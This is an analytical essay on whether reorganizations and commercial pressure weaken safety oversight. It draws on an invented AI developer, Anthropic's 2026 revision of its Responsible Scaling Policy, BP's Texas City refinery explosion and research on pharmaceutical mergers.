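How much a company loses by removing reviewers depends on how carefully they were reviewing. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each reviewer has an independent chance of catching a dangerous release, and any one reviewer can stop it.

| Reviewers | Chance that each catches the danger | Chance that the release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 50% | 50% |
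| Three careful reviewers | 50% | 13% |
| Three who each rely on the others | 20% | 51% |
| One with a stake in the release | 30% | 70% |

One reviewer who takes the work seriously does slightly better than three who leave it to each other, which is an argument for having a single owner. Extra reviewers also block useful changes. If each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless changes, three will block 27%, and some of those will be safety fixes. But a single owner who wants the release to go ahead may be worse than any of the alternatives.

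An executive in charge of both research and safety has good reason to favor launching. The benefits of a launch arrive within weeks, whereas severe harm is unlikely from any one release and may take much longer to appear. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. Glaese came from alignment work and may be more cautious than most heads of research, but a successor might not be.

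Defenders of consolidation can answer that the person who would be blamed for a disaster has the most to lose, but this is true only if that person expects to still be in the job when the blame comes. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, ran OpenAI's safety systems for two years, and Hassabis ran the merged Google DeepMind for a little over three. Each reorganization may be intended to make accountability clearer, but frequent reorganizations make it less likely that the person responsible for a decision will still be there to answer for it.

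The argument for a single owner applies most clearly to approving releases. It doesn't require the same person to manage the testers or control every way they can object. Calder could name one executive to approve releases, have the testers report to someone else, and let the head of safety take objections directly to the board committee. The testers could sit with the model builders all day, which would give them the early access that Chen wants, as long as someone outside the research division decided their pay and promotion.

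## The view that commercial pressure does the harm

Companies often reorganize because they are short of money or behind a competitor. Britain's Ministry of Defence was looking for savings when it merged its logistics commands, and Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind after delays to a major model. The harm that investigators find after reorganizations may therefore come from this pressure rather than from the reorganization itself. If so, safety work would have weakened even if every team had stayed where it was, and cancelling the reorganization would not have made the company safer.

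### Pressure on an unchanged company

Suppose a competitor releases a better model in April and Calder, the invented developer, doesn't reorganize. The chief technology officer decides that Calder can't risk missing its launch date and approves the model without waiting for the second round of safeguard tests. The testers notice, and for the next model they ask for one round instead of two. The people who produce the evidence, recommend a release, approve it and can stop it are still the same, but the company has become less careful.

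Commercial pressure can come from a shortage of money or of time. A company short of money cuts staff, training and maintenance, as BP did at its refineries after merging with Amoco. A company racing its competitors may have plenty of money but too little time, so it shortens tests and moves its best people to the next model. The largest AI developers have mostly been short of time, so evidence from industries under budget cuts may be a poor guide to them, and a bigger safety budget would only partly help.

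### The confounding problem

If commercial pressure causes both reorganizations and safety failures, the two will tend to occur together even if reorganizing does no harm. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 companies, assuming that pressure triples the rate of serious safety lapses and that reorganization has no effect on it.

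| Companies | Number | With a serious lapse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure, reorganized | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Under pressure, not reorganized | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Not under pressure, reorganized | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Not under pressure, not reorganized | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Among companies under the same commercial pressure, those that reorganized have lapses at the same rate as those that didn't. Someone who ignored pressure would find lapses at 13 of the 50 companies that reorganized (26%) and at 7 of the 50 that didn't (14%), and would wrongly conclude that reorganizing nearly doubles the risk.

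Separating the effects of commercial pressure from those of reorganization therefore depends on less common cases, in which a company came under pressure but kept its structure, or reorganized for an unrelated reason such as a leader's retirement or a court order. Accident investigators mostly study organizations that had both, as in the Nimrod case.

Even these comparisons can mislead, because a company that doesn't reorganize under pressure may be better run in other ways, which would make reorganization look worse than it is. Comparing units inside one company helps, since they share much of the same pressure, as in Ramanujam's study of errors in a financial institution. The leading AI developers all compete with each other, so a reorganization without competitive pressure is hard to find among them, though it is easier to find pressure without a merger.

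### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 without merging divisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed the next level of safeguards and they weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), depending on which safeguard was missing, and pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

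Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest.

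*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, describes a change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now starts from a lower level and will strengthen its safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Almost the same people hold decision-making power in both versions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decisions on deployment and propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. The 2026 version gives one new power to the board and the trust, which must approve a risk assessment if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models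 already pose. However, the earlier version required the executives to inform both bodies before going ahead, while the later one requires them to do so promptly after approving a risk report.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

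Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says Anthropic could not have reached the next levels of safeguards in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff knew that finding a model too capable could therefore badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

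This is the case's best evidence for the view that commercial pressure does the harm. If Karnofsky is right, pressure affected the people assessing the risks even though the structure they worked in stayed the same. The strict rule added to the pressure by making an honest answer more damaging to the company, but the damage would have been large mainly because competitors would have kept going.

Competition may still be a convenient excuse. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so few critics had mentioned the leaders' financial interest in the company. One test of the stated reason is whether Anthropic asks for rules that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought it was doing less of this than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic has since called for governments to have the power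 to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026), and its chief executive, Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That makes the stated reason more credible, although such rules would also spare Anthropic a commercial disadvantage.

### How far the case supports the view

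The case shows fairly clearly that a developer can loosen a safety commitment under competitive pressure without a merger. Lost posts and confused reporting lines can't easily explain the change, since the same two executives and the same board had the power to change the commitment before and after. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Google had merged its labs by then, so the reasoning isn't peculiar to Anthropic's structure.

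The loosening also began earlier. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated a higher level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

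A company can weaken its promises without making its models less safe. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they came to see the rewrite more favorably because it added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. This is modest evidence against the idea that pressure weakens all safety work, because Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress.

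The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy, in which case the rewrite changed Anthropic's stated commitment more than its likely behavior.

A change of people may also have played a part. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. People who see reorganization as a hazard would recognize the pattern of a newcomer taking over a rule that others made. The pattern fits only loosely here, because Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and knew what they were for.

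On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Its 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers for a model that dramatically sped up AI development. Since rewriting the policy in February, Anthropic has only recommended that level of security to the industry. The old rule might not have applied yet, because Anthropic based its conclusion on the models it expects to build and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. It had also revised the threshold since February, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that staff would find it easier to admit that a model had dangerous abilities once doing so no longer meant a pause, but a company about to sell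 shares has legal reasons to disclose such things anyway.

### Pressure needs a route

People who regard reorganization as a hazard can accept all of this and still reply that, even under pressure, somebody has to shorten a test, overrule a reviewer or rewrite a rule. Whether they can depends on who holds the decision rights. At Calder, a head of safety who chairs the review council can make it awkward for the chief technology officer to skip the second round of tests. If a merger abolishes that post, the chief technology officer can skip that round more easily under the same pressure.

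At Anthropic, commercial pressure worked through amendments to the policy, so reorganization is only one of several routes. The policy has been easy to amend. The changelog in its July 2026 version lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Some amendments have strengthened oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Amendments also leave a public record, and critics could compare the old and new texts as soon as Anthropic published version 3.0. If a company weakened its reviews by moving a reviewer to another division, outsiders would probably have no texts to compare.

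Pressure and reorganization may also each do more harm when the other is present. Suppose the rate of serious lapses is 10% with neither, 12% with reorganization alone, 20% with pressure alone and 40% with both. Pressure then adds 10 percentage points at a company that doesn't reorganize and 28 at one that does. In that case, the question of which one caused a given failure would have no single answer. Someone who thinks pressure is the root cause could still have good reason to control reorganizations, because a developer can't end the competition but can postpone a merger until after a pending release or keep the post of the person who might object.

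### Where the three views disagree

The table gives each view in a simple form, and many people would combine parts of all three.

| Disputed point | Reorganization is itself a hazard | Consolidation makes responsibility clearer | Commercial pressure does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does restructuring harm safety beyond the pressure behind it? | Yes, because it breaks arrangements that nobody wrote down | Not if it leaves one person clearly in charge | Very little |
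| Does combining research organizations cost expertise and continuity? | Yes, and the company may not notice for years | Somewhat, but safety staff gain access to the models and teams stop duplicating work | People leave because of the pressure, with or without a merger |
| Can someone still stop a release afterwards? | Perhaps not, if the post or the reporting line has gone | Yes, and staff know who it is | On paper, but that person will rarely do it |
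| Do written commitments carry over? | Only if someone reassigns each duty | Yes, because one owner can enforce them | Only until they become expensive |
| Does assessing a reorganization beforehand help? | Yes, because ordinary work won't reveal what the company has lost | Somewhat, but it can delay useful changes | Not much, because the pressure remains |

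## BP's merger with Amoco and the Texas City explosion

The oil company BP merged with its American rival Amoco on 31 December 1998 and took over Amoco's refinery at Texas City, near Houston. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. In the years between, BP reorganized the refinery several times and cut its budget, so this case, like the loss of Nimrod XV230, involves both reorganization and cost cutting. Their effects are somewhat easier to separate here, because the cuts began under Amoco, long before the merger, and because BP owned four other American refineries that can be compared with Texas City.

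### The explosion

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting part of the isomerization unit, which makes components for high-octane gasoline, after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out. The gauge they relied on covered only the bottom 9 feet. Shortly after 1 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid, when the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound.

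The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency releases. The drum filled too, and liquid shot out of its stack, which opened straight into the air and had no flare to burn off releases. Nearly a full tanker truck's worth of gasoline fell on the refinery in under two minutes, the agency's chair told Congress in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007). An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

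### What BP changed after the merger

Amoco had a large central safety department. Its process safety group, based in Chicago, worked to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than everyday injuries to workers, and reported to the senior vice president in charge of the oil business. After the merger, BP disbanded the group and gave its function to a single adviser in the London head office. Most process safety work passed to about 120 new business units, including the Texas City refinery. Voluntary committees replaced the formal organization, but they did little more than share good practice. The former Amoco refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications, though nobody updated them any longer.

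Further changes followed at Texas City:

- 1999: The refinery becomes a business unit, still under its Amoco manager. One control-room operator takes over two process units that previously had an operator each.
- 2000: The process safety department starts reporting to the manager of engineering and inspection instead of the chair of the refinery's process safety committee.
- 2001: BP combines the refinery with four chemical plants in a complex called South Houston. The process safety staff join a group that serves all five sites, and the isomerization unit moves to the chemicals business.
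- Around the end of 2001: The director of South Houston leaves, and a successor arrives from London. A new head of the refinery follows in 2002.
- April 2004: BP dissolves South Houston. The isomerization unit returns to the refinery, and the process safety staff join a new safety department under a new manager.
- June 2004: BP abolishes the post of the refinery's head, and the former South Houston director takes charge.

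The refinery had nine plant managers after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Some of that turnover may date from Amoco's time, and the person in charge on the day of the explosion had overseen the site for about three years. But a few weeks before the explosion, safety consultants from the Telos Group told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time. Merritt argued that the turnover encouraged short-term decisions, because managers could be rewarded for meeting a cost target and leave before the consequences appeared. Employees also learned to expect any new safety initiative to be short-lived.

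BP's policy required managers to make sure organizational changes didn't weaken safety. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, managers at Texas City discussed the changes in leadership and structure but generally didn't put them through the refinery's formal review procedure. They did use the procedure for two smaller changes. In 1999, when one operator took over two units, reviewers recommended that a second operator help during start-ups and shutdowns. In 2001, when BP added a third unit to the same job, reviewers repeated that recommendation and also called for either a simulator or regular emergency drills.

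BP followed little of this. It brought in a second operator only for certain stages of an isomerization start-up and didn't require one for the section that exploded. The refinery's records listed a drill program, but auditors found no evidence of one. BP estimated that running the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. On 23 March one operator ran all three and handled the start-up, after working 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

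The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety implications of its changes to personnel, policy and organization. The two reviews BP did carry out suggest that such reviews help only if someone makes sure managers act on the findings. Both identified a weakness that mattered on the day of the explosion but made almost no difference. The refinery's procedure called for managers to address all safety recommendations before authorizing a change, but they didn't always do so.

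### What London knew

BP gave the head of each business unit wide freedom and judged the results through performance contracts. At Texas City, cost categories made up 50% of the bonus plan and safety 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only measure of safety was the rate of recordable injuries. That rate includes injuries such as falls and cuts, but it is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board draws on the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who argues that top managers create an organization's culture through what they pay attention to, measure and fund. This may explain how BP's decentralized structure could do harm even if every refinery manager cared about preventing explosions. BP's executives in London delegated process safety but kept control of budgets and watched the injury rate, so refinery managers faced steady demands about budgets and injuries and few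 about anything else. Under Amoco, a central group backed by a senior vice president had at least been able to make demands about process safety.

A second inquiry looked more closely at BP's headquarters. In August 2005, the federal investigators urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety oversight. The resulting Baker Panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had given refinery managers a great deal of discretion without clearly defining their process safety duties or holding them accountable for those duties (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP's refining business had no senior leader for process safety. Headquarters also overloaded refinery staff with initiatives, which may itself have weakened safety. The panel judged that BP's board had not made sure that management ran an effective process safety system.

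The two inquiries differ most on the role of money. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost cutting and a failure to invest had impaired process safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety work for budgetary reasons. Both statements can be true, since cuts can cause unintended harm. The panel's caution is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because the panel had instructions not to assign blame or look for the root causes of the explosion, and it did find that BP had not always provided enough resources.

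The inquiries also produced different evidence about what BP's executives knew. The Baker Panel described a reporting system that combined the refineries' figures as they passed up the company, so the formal reports did not show the results of individual refineries. It left open whether executives had missed the warning signs or had failed to respond to them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's evidence points to both. An annual report to BP's chief executive for 2004 praised improvements in safety and left out that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City. But that October, the head of refining and marketing and other senior executives had seen a presentation on the deaths. In February 2005, two vice presidents responsible for refining heard the main findings of the Telos consultants, including concern about budget cuts and the condition of the plant. Refining executives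 considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

Decentralization can explain why bad news dropped out of the formal reports. It explains less well why people who had heard the news in person did not act. They seem to have misread it because they used the wrong measure, and a centralized company could make the same mistake.

### The budget before and after the merger

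In 1999 the chief executive of the newly merged BP set business units a goal of cutting their cash costs by at least 25% between 1998 and 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full reduction. Texas City nearly met the target by 1999, when its fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, were 23% below their 1998 level after adjustment for inflation. Capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law fell by $33 million, or 45%. The central training staff for the refinery and its sister plants shrank from 28 in 1998 to eight in 2004.

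Amoco had been cutting for years by then. An internal BP study in 2002, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, found that the refinery's fixed costs had fallen by 52% between 1992 and 1999. Together with the 23% figure, this gives a rough division between the two owners:

- Set fixed costs in 1992 at 100. A fall of 52% leaves 48 in 1999.
- If costs fell by 23% in the last year alone, they stood at about 62 in 1998.
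- Amoco therefore cut about 38 points in six years, and BP cut about 14 in one.

On these figures, almost three-quarters of the reduction came before the merger. But Amoco's cuts averaged 7% or 8% a year, and BP's first cut was about three times as deep. The two percentages come from different BP documents, which may define costs differently, so the split between the periods before and after the merger is approximate.

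The merger was partly responsible for the first BP cut, which was a goal for the merged company. But BP also ordered cuts without a merger. In late 2004 its refining executives asked Texas City to cut another 25%, from the 2005 budget. The refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, the most of any in the company. Its head argued that the cut was too large and got less than half of it restored. An independent Amoco would probably have kept cutting too, though perhaps more slowly, since in 1994 it had already studied reducing the refinery's staff by 18% to 31%.

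Merritt told Congress that the refinery's spending rose between 2000 and 2004, but that most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergency needs instead of chronic equipment problems. A refinery that has put off maintenance for a decade can spend more each year and still deteriorate, because the money goes to fixing breakdowns.

### The faults BP inherited

The blowdown drum is the clearest example of a danger that predates BP's merger with Amoco. An Amoco standard first issued in 1977 prohibited new drums of this kind and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major modifications. In 1992 OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, cited a similar drum at Texas City as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a 1994 settlement. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have removed all such drums. In 1997 it replaced the isomerization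 unit's corroded 1950s drum with a similar one and still did not connect it to a flare.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's timeline lists eight serious releases or fires involving this drum between 1994 and 2004, five of them under Amoco. In February 1994, operators relying on a faulty gauge overfilled another tower in the same unit, much as happened in 2005. Amoco still had its central process safety group throughout these years, but that evidently didn't ensure that the company learned from its accidents or followed its own standard.

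BP also had chances to reduce the danger. In 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve the isomerization unit as well. The refinery's managers chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. In most of the tower's 17 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, the pressure and liquid level rose unusually high, but nobody at BP investigated these start-ups as near-misses.

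The table sorts the main conditions behind the explosion by how closely they can be tied to the merger and to cost cutting. The ratings are judgements, and other readers of the evidence might rate some conditions one step higher or lower.

| Condition on 23 March 2005 | When it arose | Link to the merger | Link to cost cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drum with an open stack and no flare | 1950s; Amoco renewed it in 1997 | Weak | Strong, under both owners |
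| Faulty gauge and alarms | Maintenance spending fell throughout the 1990s | Weak | Strong, mostly under Amoco |
| One operator for three units | 1999 and 2001 | Moderate, since the merger helped prompt the 1999 cut | Strong |
| Poorly trained operators | Training staff fell from 1998 to 2004 | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong |
| Abnormal start-ups that nobody investigated | By 2000; Amoco had neglected similar warnings | Moderate, since BP disbanded the central group | Weak |
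| Trailers close to the unit | From September 2004 | Weak | Weak; the location was convenient |
| Little pressure from headquarters over process safety | From 1999 | Strong | Moderate, since decentralizing also saved money |

### Disruption or a worse structure?

A merger can weaken safety because the change disrupts work or because the new structure is worse than the old one. The harm from a worse structure continues after everyone has adjusted. People who regard reorganization itself as a hazard are mostly concerned with disruption. The repeated changes of leadership at Texas City fit that concern, but much of the other evidence suggests that the new structure weakened safety.

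BP's decentralized management had caused problems at Grangemouth, a Scottish refinery that BP had not acquired from Amoco, where a large fire and two other serious incidents occurred in 2000. Britain's HSE found that decentralized management had impaired BP's strategy for preventing major accidents, and BP's own review found too much emphasis on short-term cost reduction. The merger extended this management style to Texas City, which had central standards and a central safety group under Amoco. Merritt also saw striking similarities between Texas City and BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, where consultants investigating two incidents in 2006 reported top-down budget targets, divided accountability and a corrosion team four levels below senior leadership. Merritt relied on the consultants' report and had not investigated the pipelines independently.

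BP's five American refineries allow a crude test of whether mergers damage safety culture. Texas City and Whiting, in Indiana, came from Amoco. Carson and Cherry Point, on the West Coast, came from the oil company ARCO, which BP bought in 2000. BP had owned the fifth, at Toledo in Ohio, before either deal. The Baker Panel found serious process safety problems at all five. It described relations between managers and workers as very open and trusting at Cherry Point and generally so at Carson, but it found no such trust at Texas City, Whiting or Toledo. If disruption from a merger were the main cause, Toledo should have done better than Cherry Point, but it did worse. This counts against the idea that a merger by itself ruins a safety culture, although five refineries are too few to settle the question and trust is only one part of safety.

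The panel added that some of the problems seemed to come from systems that were in place before BP took ownership. Jack Philley, a process safety specialist cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, warns that a company that buys an older plant may take a long time to bring it up to its own standards, or may never find the money to do so. The buyer then carries more risk than it did before the purchase, even if the plant itself is no more dangerous.

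BP also had six years to correct the effects of the merger. In 2002 the new director of South Houston found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study, which BP shared with executives in London, counted more than 80 releases of flammable or similar hydrocarbons in two years and reported serious concern about a major accident. From then on, BP's failure to repair the damage was itself a cause of the explosion, regardless of who had done the damage. The merger may still have contributed, because it set up the structure in which executives responded so weakly, but each later decision that could have gone differently reduces its share of the responsibility.

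### The problem of hindsight

Investigators who know that a tower overflowed can search backwards for every decision that led to it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and a similar search at a refinery that never exploded might also turn up years of complaints about budgets and managers. The Baker Panel's findings give this some support, because staff tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, and four of them had no comparable disaster.

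However, many of the warnings at Texas City were in writing before the explosion. In January 2005 the Telos consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among the staff. The following month the refinery's safety manager wrote of being "on the verge of something bigger happening". The investigators may have singled out these documents because of the explosion, but the people who wrote them didn't know it would happen.

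One of the best-known warnings came in a safety plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, which stated that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Accidents there had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years, an average of one about every 16 months. Anyone who knew that record could have made the same prediction in almost any year, including under Amoco.

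The warnings also tended to concern parts of the refinery other than the isomerization unit, which exploded. The 2002 study recommended $235 million in extra maintenance spending, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities instead of process units like that one. Process safety audits in 2001 and 2004 produced no findings that named the unit. Staff had good reason to expect a serious accident, but they could not easily have predicted where it would happen.

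Hindsight matters most for the least direct causes. Connecting the explosion to the decision to leave one operator in charge of several units takes few assumptions, since a review at the time recommended a second operator and the lone operator was overloaded on the day. Blaming the closure of the Chicago process safety group requires a larger assumption, that the group would have noticed the abnormal start-ups and made somebody correct the cause. Amoco's record with the same drum gives little reason to be confident of that.

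## What drug company mergers did to research

BP's merger with Amoco is a single case, but drug companies have merged often enough to test more broadly whether combining research organizations causes a loss of expertise and continuity. *The moderating role of absorptive capacity and the differential effects of acquisitions* traces 32 large drug companies in 1990 to only 12 in 2013. Economists can compare merged companies with those that stayed independent. They can also follow individual scientists between employers, because drug researchers file many patents.

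### An insider's account

John LaMattina ran Pfizer's research laboratories from 2003 to 2007, according to BioSpace's *M&A is Poison For R&D*. In a 2011 article, he called the effect of mergers on research "devastating". Pharmafile's *Mergers and spending cuts damaging drug research* reports that he blamed the industry's falling productivity on very large mergers and the budget cuts that came with them. He rejected the usual explanations of harder science and stricter regulation.

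In LaMattina's account, the disruption starts when the merged company has to compare the projects from both sides and postpones decisions about them until it has finished. It then closes sites, and scientists leave. A project can lose months this way even if nobody cancels it.

LaMattina saw this firsthand, but he had also led one of the laboratories whose output disappointed investors, so he had some reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the laboratories.

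### Pfizer and Wyeth

Pfizer agreed to buy its rival Wyeth in January 2009 and completed the purchase that October. It then cut nearly 20% of its development pipeline, according to *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of research on finding new uses for existing drugs. Most of the abandoned drugs were in the first phase of human trials, and three were in the second.

Pfizer seems to have ended some projects because they didn't fit the merged company, regardless of their scientific merit. It dropped its own anxiety drug, imagabalin, reportedly because Pfizer and Wyeth each already sold a successful drug with similar effects. It also withdrew an application to market Lyrica, an existing drug for seizures and nerve pain, for anxiety. Anxiety was not among the merged company's priorities, which included cancer, pain and diabetes.

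*Create a translational medicine knowledge repository* describes Pfizer's plans, after it bought Wyeth, to move drug discovery out of Groton, Connecticut, its largest research site, and to close its laboratories in Sandwich, England. The article argues that mergers, downsizing and outsourcing together reduced companies' in-house expertise and institutional memory. Both sites had belonged to Pfizer before the purchase, so the upheaval affected Pfizer's own scientists as well as Wyeth's.

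The merger was not the only reason for the cuts. Pfizer's US patent on Lipitor, a cholesterol drug and the company's best seller, was due to expire in 2011. Pfizer would probably have cut research and closed some laboratories even if it had not bought Wyeth.

### Merged companies and their rivals

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 with those that didn't, covering 27 mergers among the largest companies. On average, the merged companies did worse in both research spending and patents.

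Patents mainly measure discovery. Companies usually apply for a patent after finding a promising compound but before testing it on people, and most such compounds never become drugs.

An earlier working-paper version, Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation*, gives separate estimates for each year. The table converts them from logarithms to ordinary percentages.

| Year | Research spending, growth relative to unmerged companies | New patents, growth relative to unmerged companies |
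|---|---|---|
| Year of the merger | −5% | −15% |
| First year after | −4% | +7% |
| Second year after | −6% | −12% |
| Third year after | −7% | −27% |

The patent figures are noisy, and those for the first and second years could easily be due to chance. The spending figures are steadier, and compound to a research budget about 20% smaller than if it had grown as fast as those of unmerged companies. Ornaghi later summarized the published study as finding falls of 5–10% in spending and 10–20% in patents, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Merged companies were still falling further behind in the third year, so the effect seems to be more than a brief distraction.

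Ornaghi found larger declines where the two companies had worked on similar compounds, the opposite of what an executive merging two laboratories in the same field would hope for. One possible reason is that similar companies have more duplicate posts to cut, and the knowledge leaves with the people. However, Ornaghi's calculation doesn't cleanly separate the effect of similarity from the effect of merging itself. The working paper also looked for signs that the companies had learned from each other. If they had, patents that built on both companies' earlier work should have been especially influential, but these patents were cited no more often than others.

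*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied 65 mergers in Europe between 1991 and 2007, comparing each merged company with unmerged companies that had looked similar beforehand. The merged companies' patents fell by about 30% and their research spending by about 20%. Their rivals also declined, by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*.

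The result for rivals complicates LaMattina's account. The merger gave rivals no portfolios to combine or sites to close, so disruption can't explain why they did less research. Haucap and colleagues show that weaker competition could, since a company has less reason to race when it has one fewer competitor. Weaker competition may also account for part of the decline at the merged companies, so the whole 30% can't be attributed to lost expertise.

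### Companies with weak pipelines

Drug companies tend to merge when their own research is going badly or their best patents are about to expire. In *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries*, Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007) studied 383 companies from 1988 to 2001. They found that large companies merged because they expected idle capacity after patents expired or had gaps in their pipelines. Small ones mostly sold themselves to escape financial trouble. More recently, Ropes & Gray's *In Reuters article Emily Oldshue discussed factors driving fast pace* (2026) links 2026 biotechnology deals, worth $84 billion in the first quarter, partly to upcoming patent losses.

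Comparing merged drug companies with healthier ones makes mergers look more harmful than they are. Suppose a company loses a patent and would cut its research budget by 12% even without a merger. It merges and cuts the budget by 20%. An economist who compares it with a healthy company whose budget stayed level would attribute the whole 20% cut to the merger. A fairer comparison, with an unmerged company that lost a similar patent, would attribute only 8 percentage points to the merger.

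Economists look for such comparisons by estimating each company's likelihood of merging from its size, finances and products, then matching merged companies with unmerged ones that were about equally likely to merge. When Danzon and colleagues did this, the apparent harm to research budgets disappeared. Research spending, sales and staff changed in much the same way at large companies that merged as at similar companies that didn't.

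Ornaghi suggests that the findings disagree because Danzon and colleagues began measuring only in the first year after a merger, so they would have missed any cuts that managers made at once. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ornaghi's own estimates show spending falling behind in the second and third years as well. Ornaghi's published study also used matching and still found that merged companies did worse. Twenty-seven mergers is a small enough sample that reasonable choices of method can change the result.

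There is some evidence against a large bias. Before merging, the merged companies in Ornaghi's sample spent about the same share of sales on research as the others and got about as many patents for the money. But Ornaghi accepts that the fall in sales and staff at merged companies can't be blamed on the mergers, since expiring patents would have caused much of it anyway. Drug companies pay for research largely out of sales, so the same doubt must apply to at least part of the fall in research spending. Matching can't remove that doubt completely, because managers may know that an important project is failing long before outsiders do.

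### Projects that buyers stopped

A buyer may also end research on purpose. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. A purchased project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that worked in the same way against the same kind of disease. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than other purchased projects, though the two groups had progressed at similar rates before the purchases.

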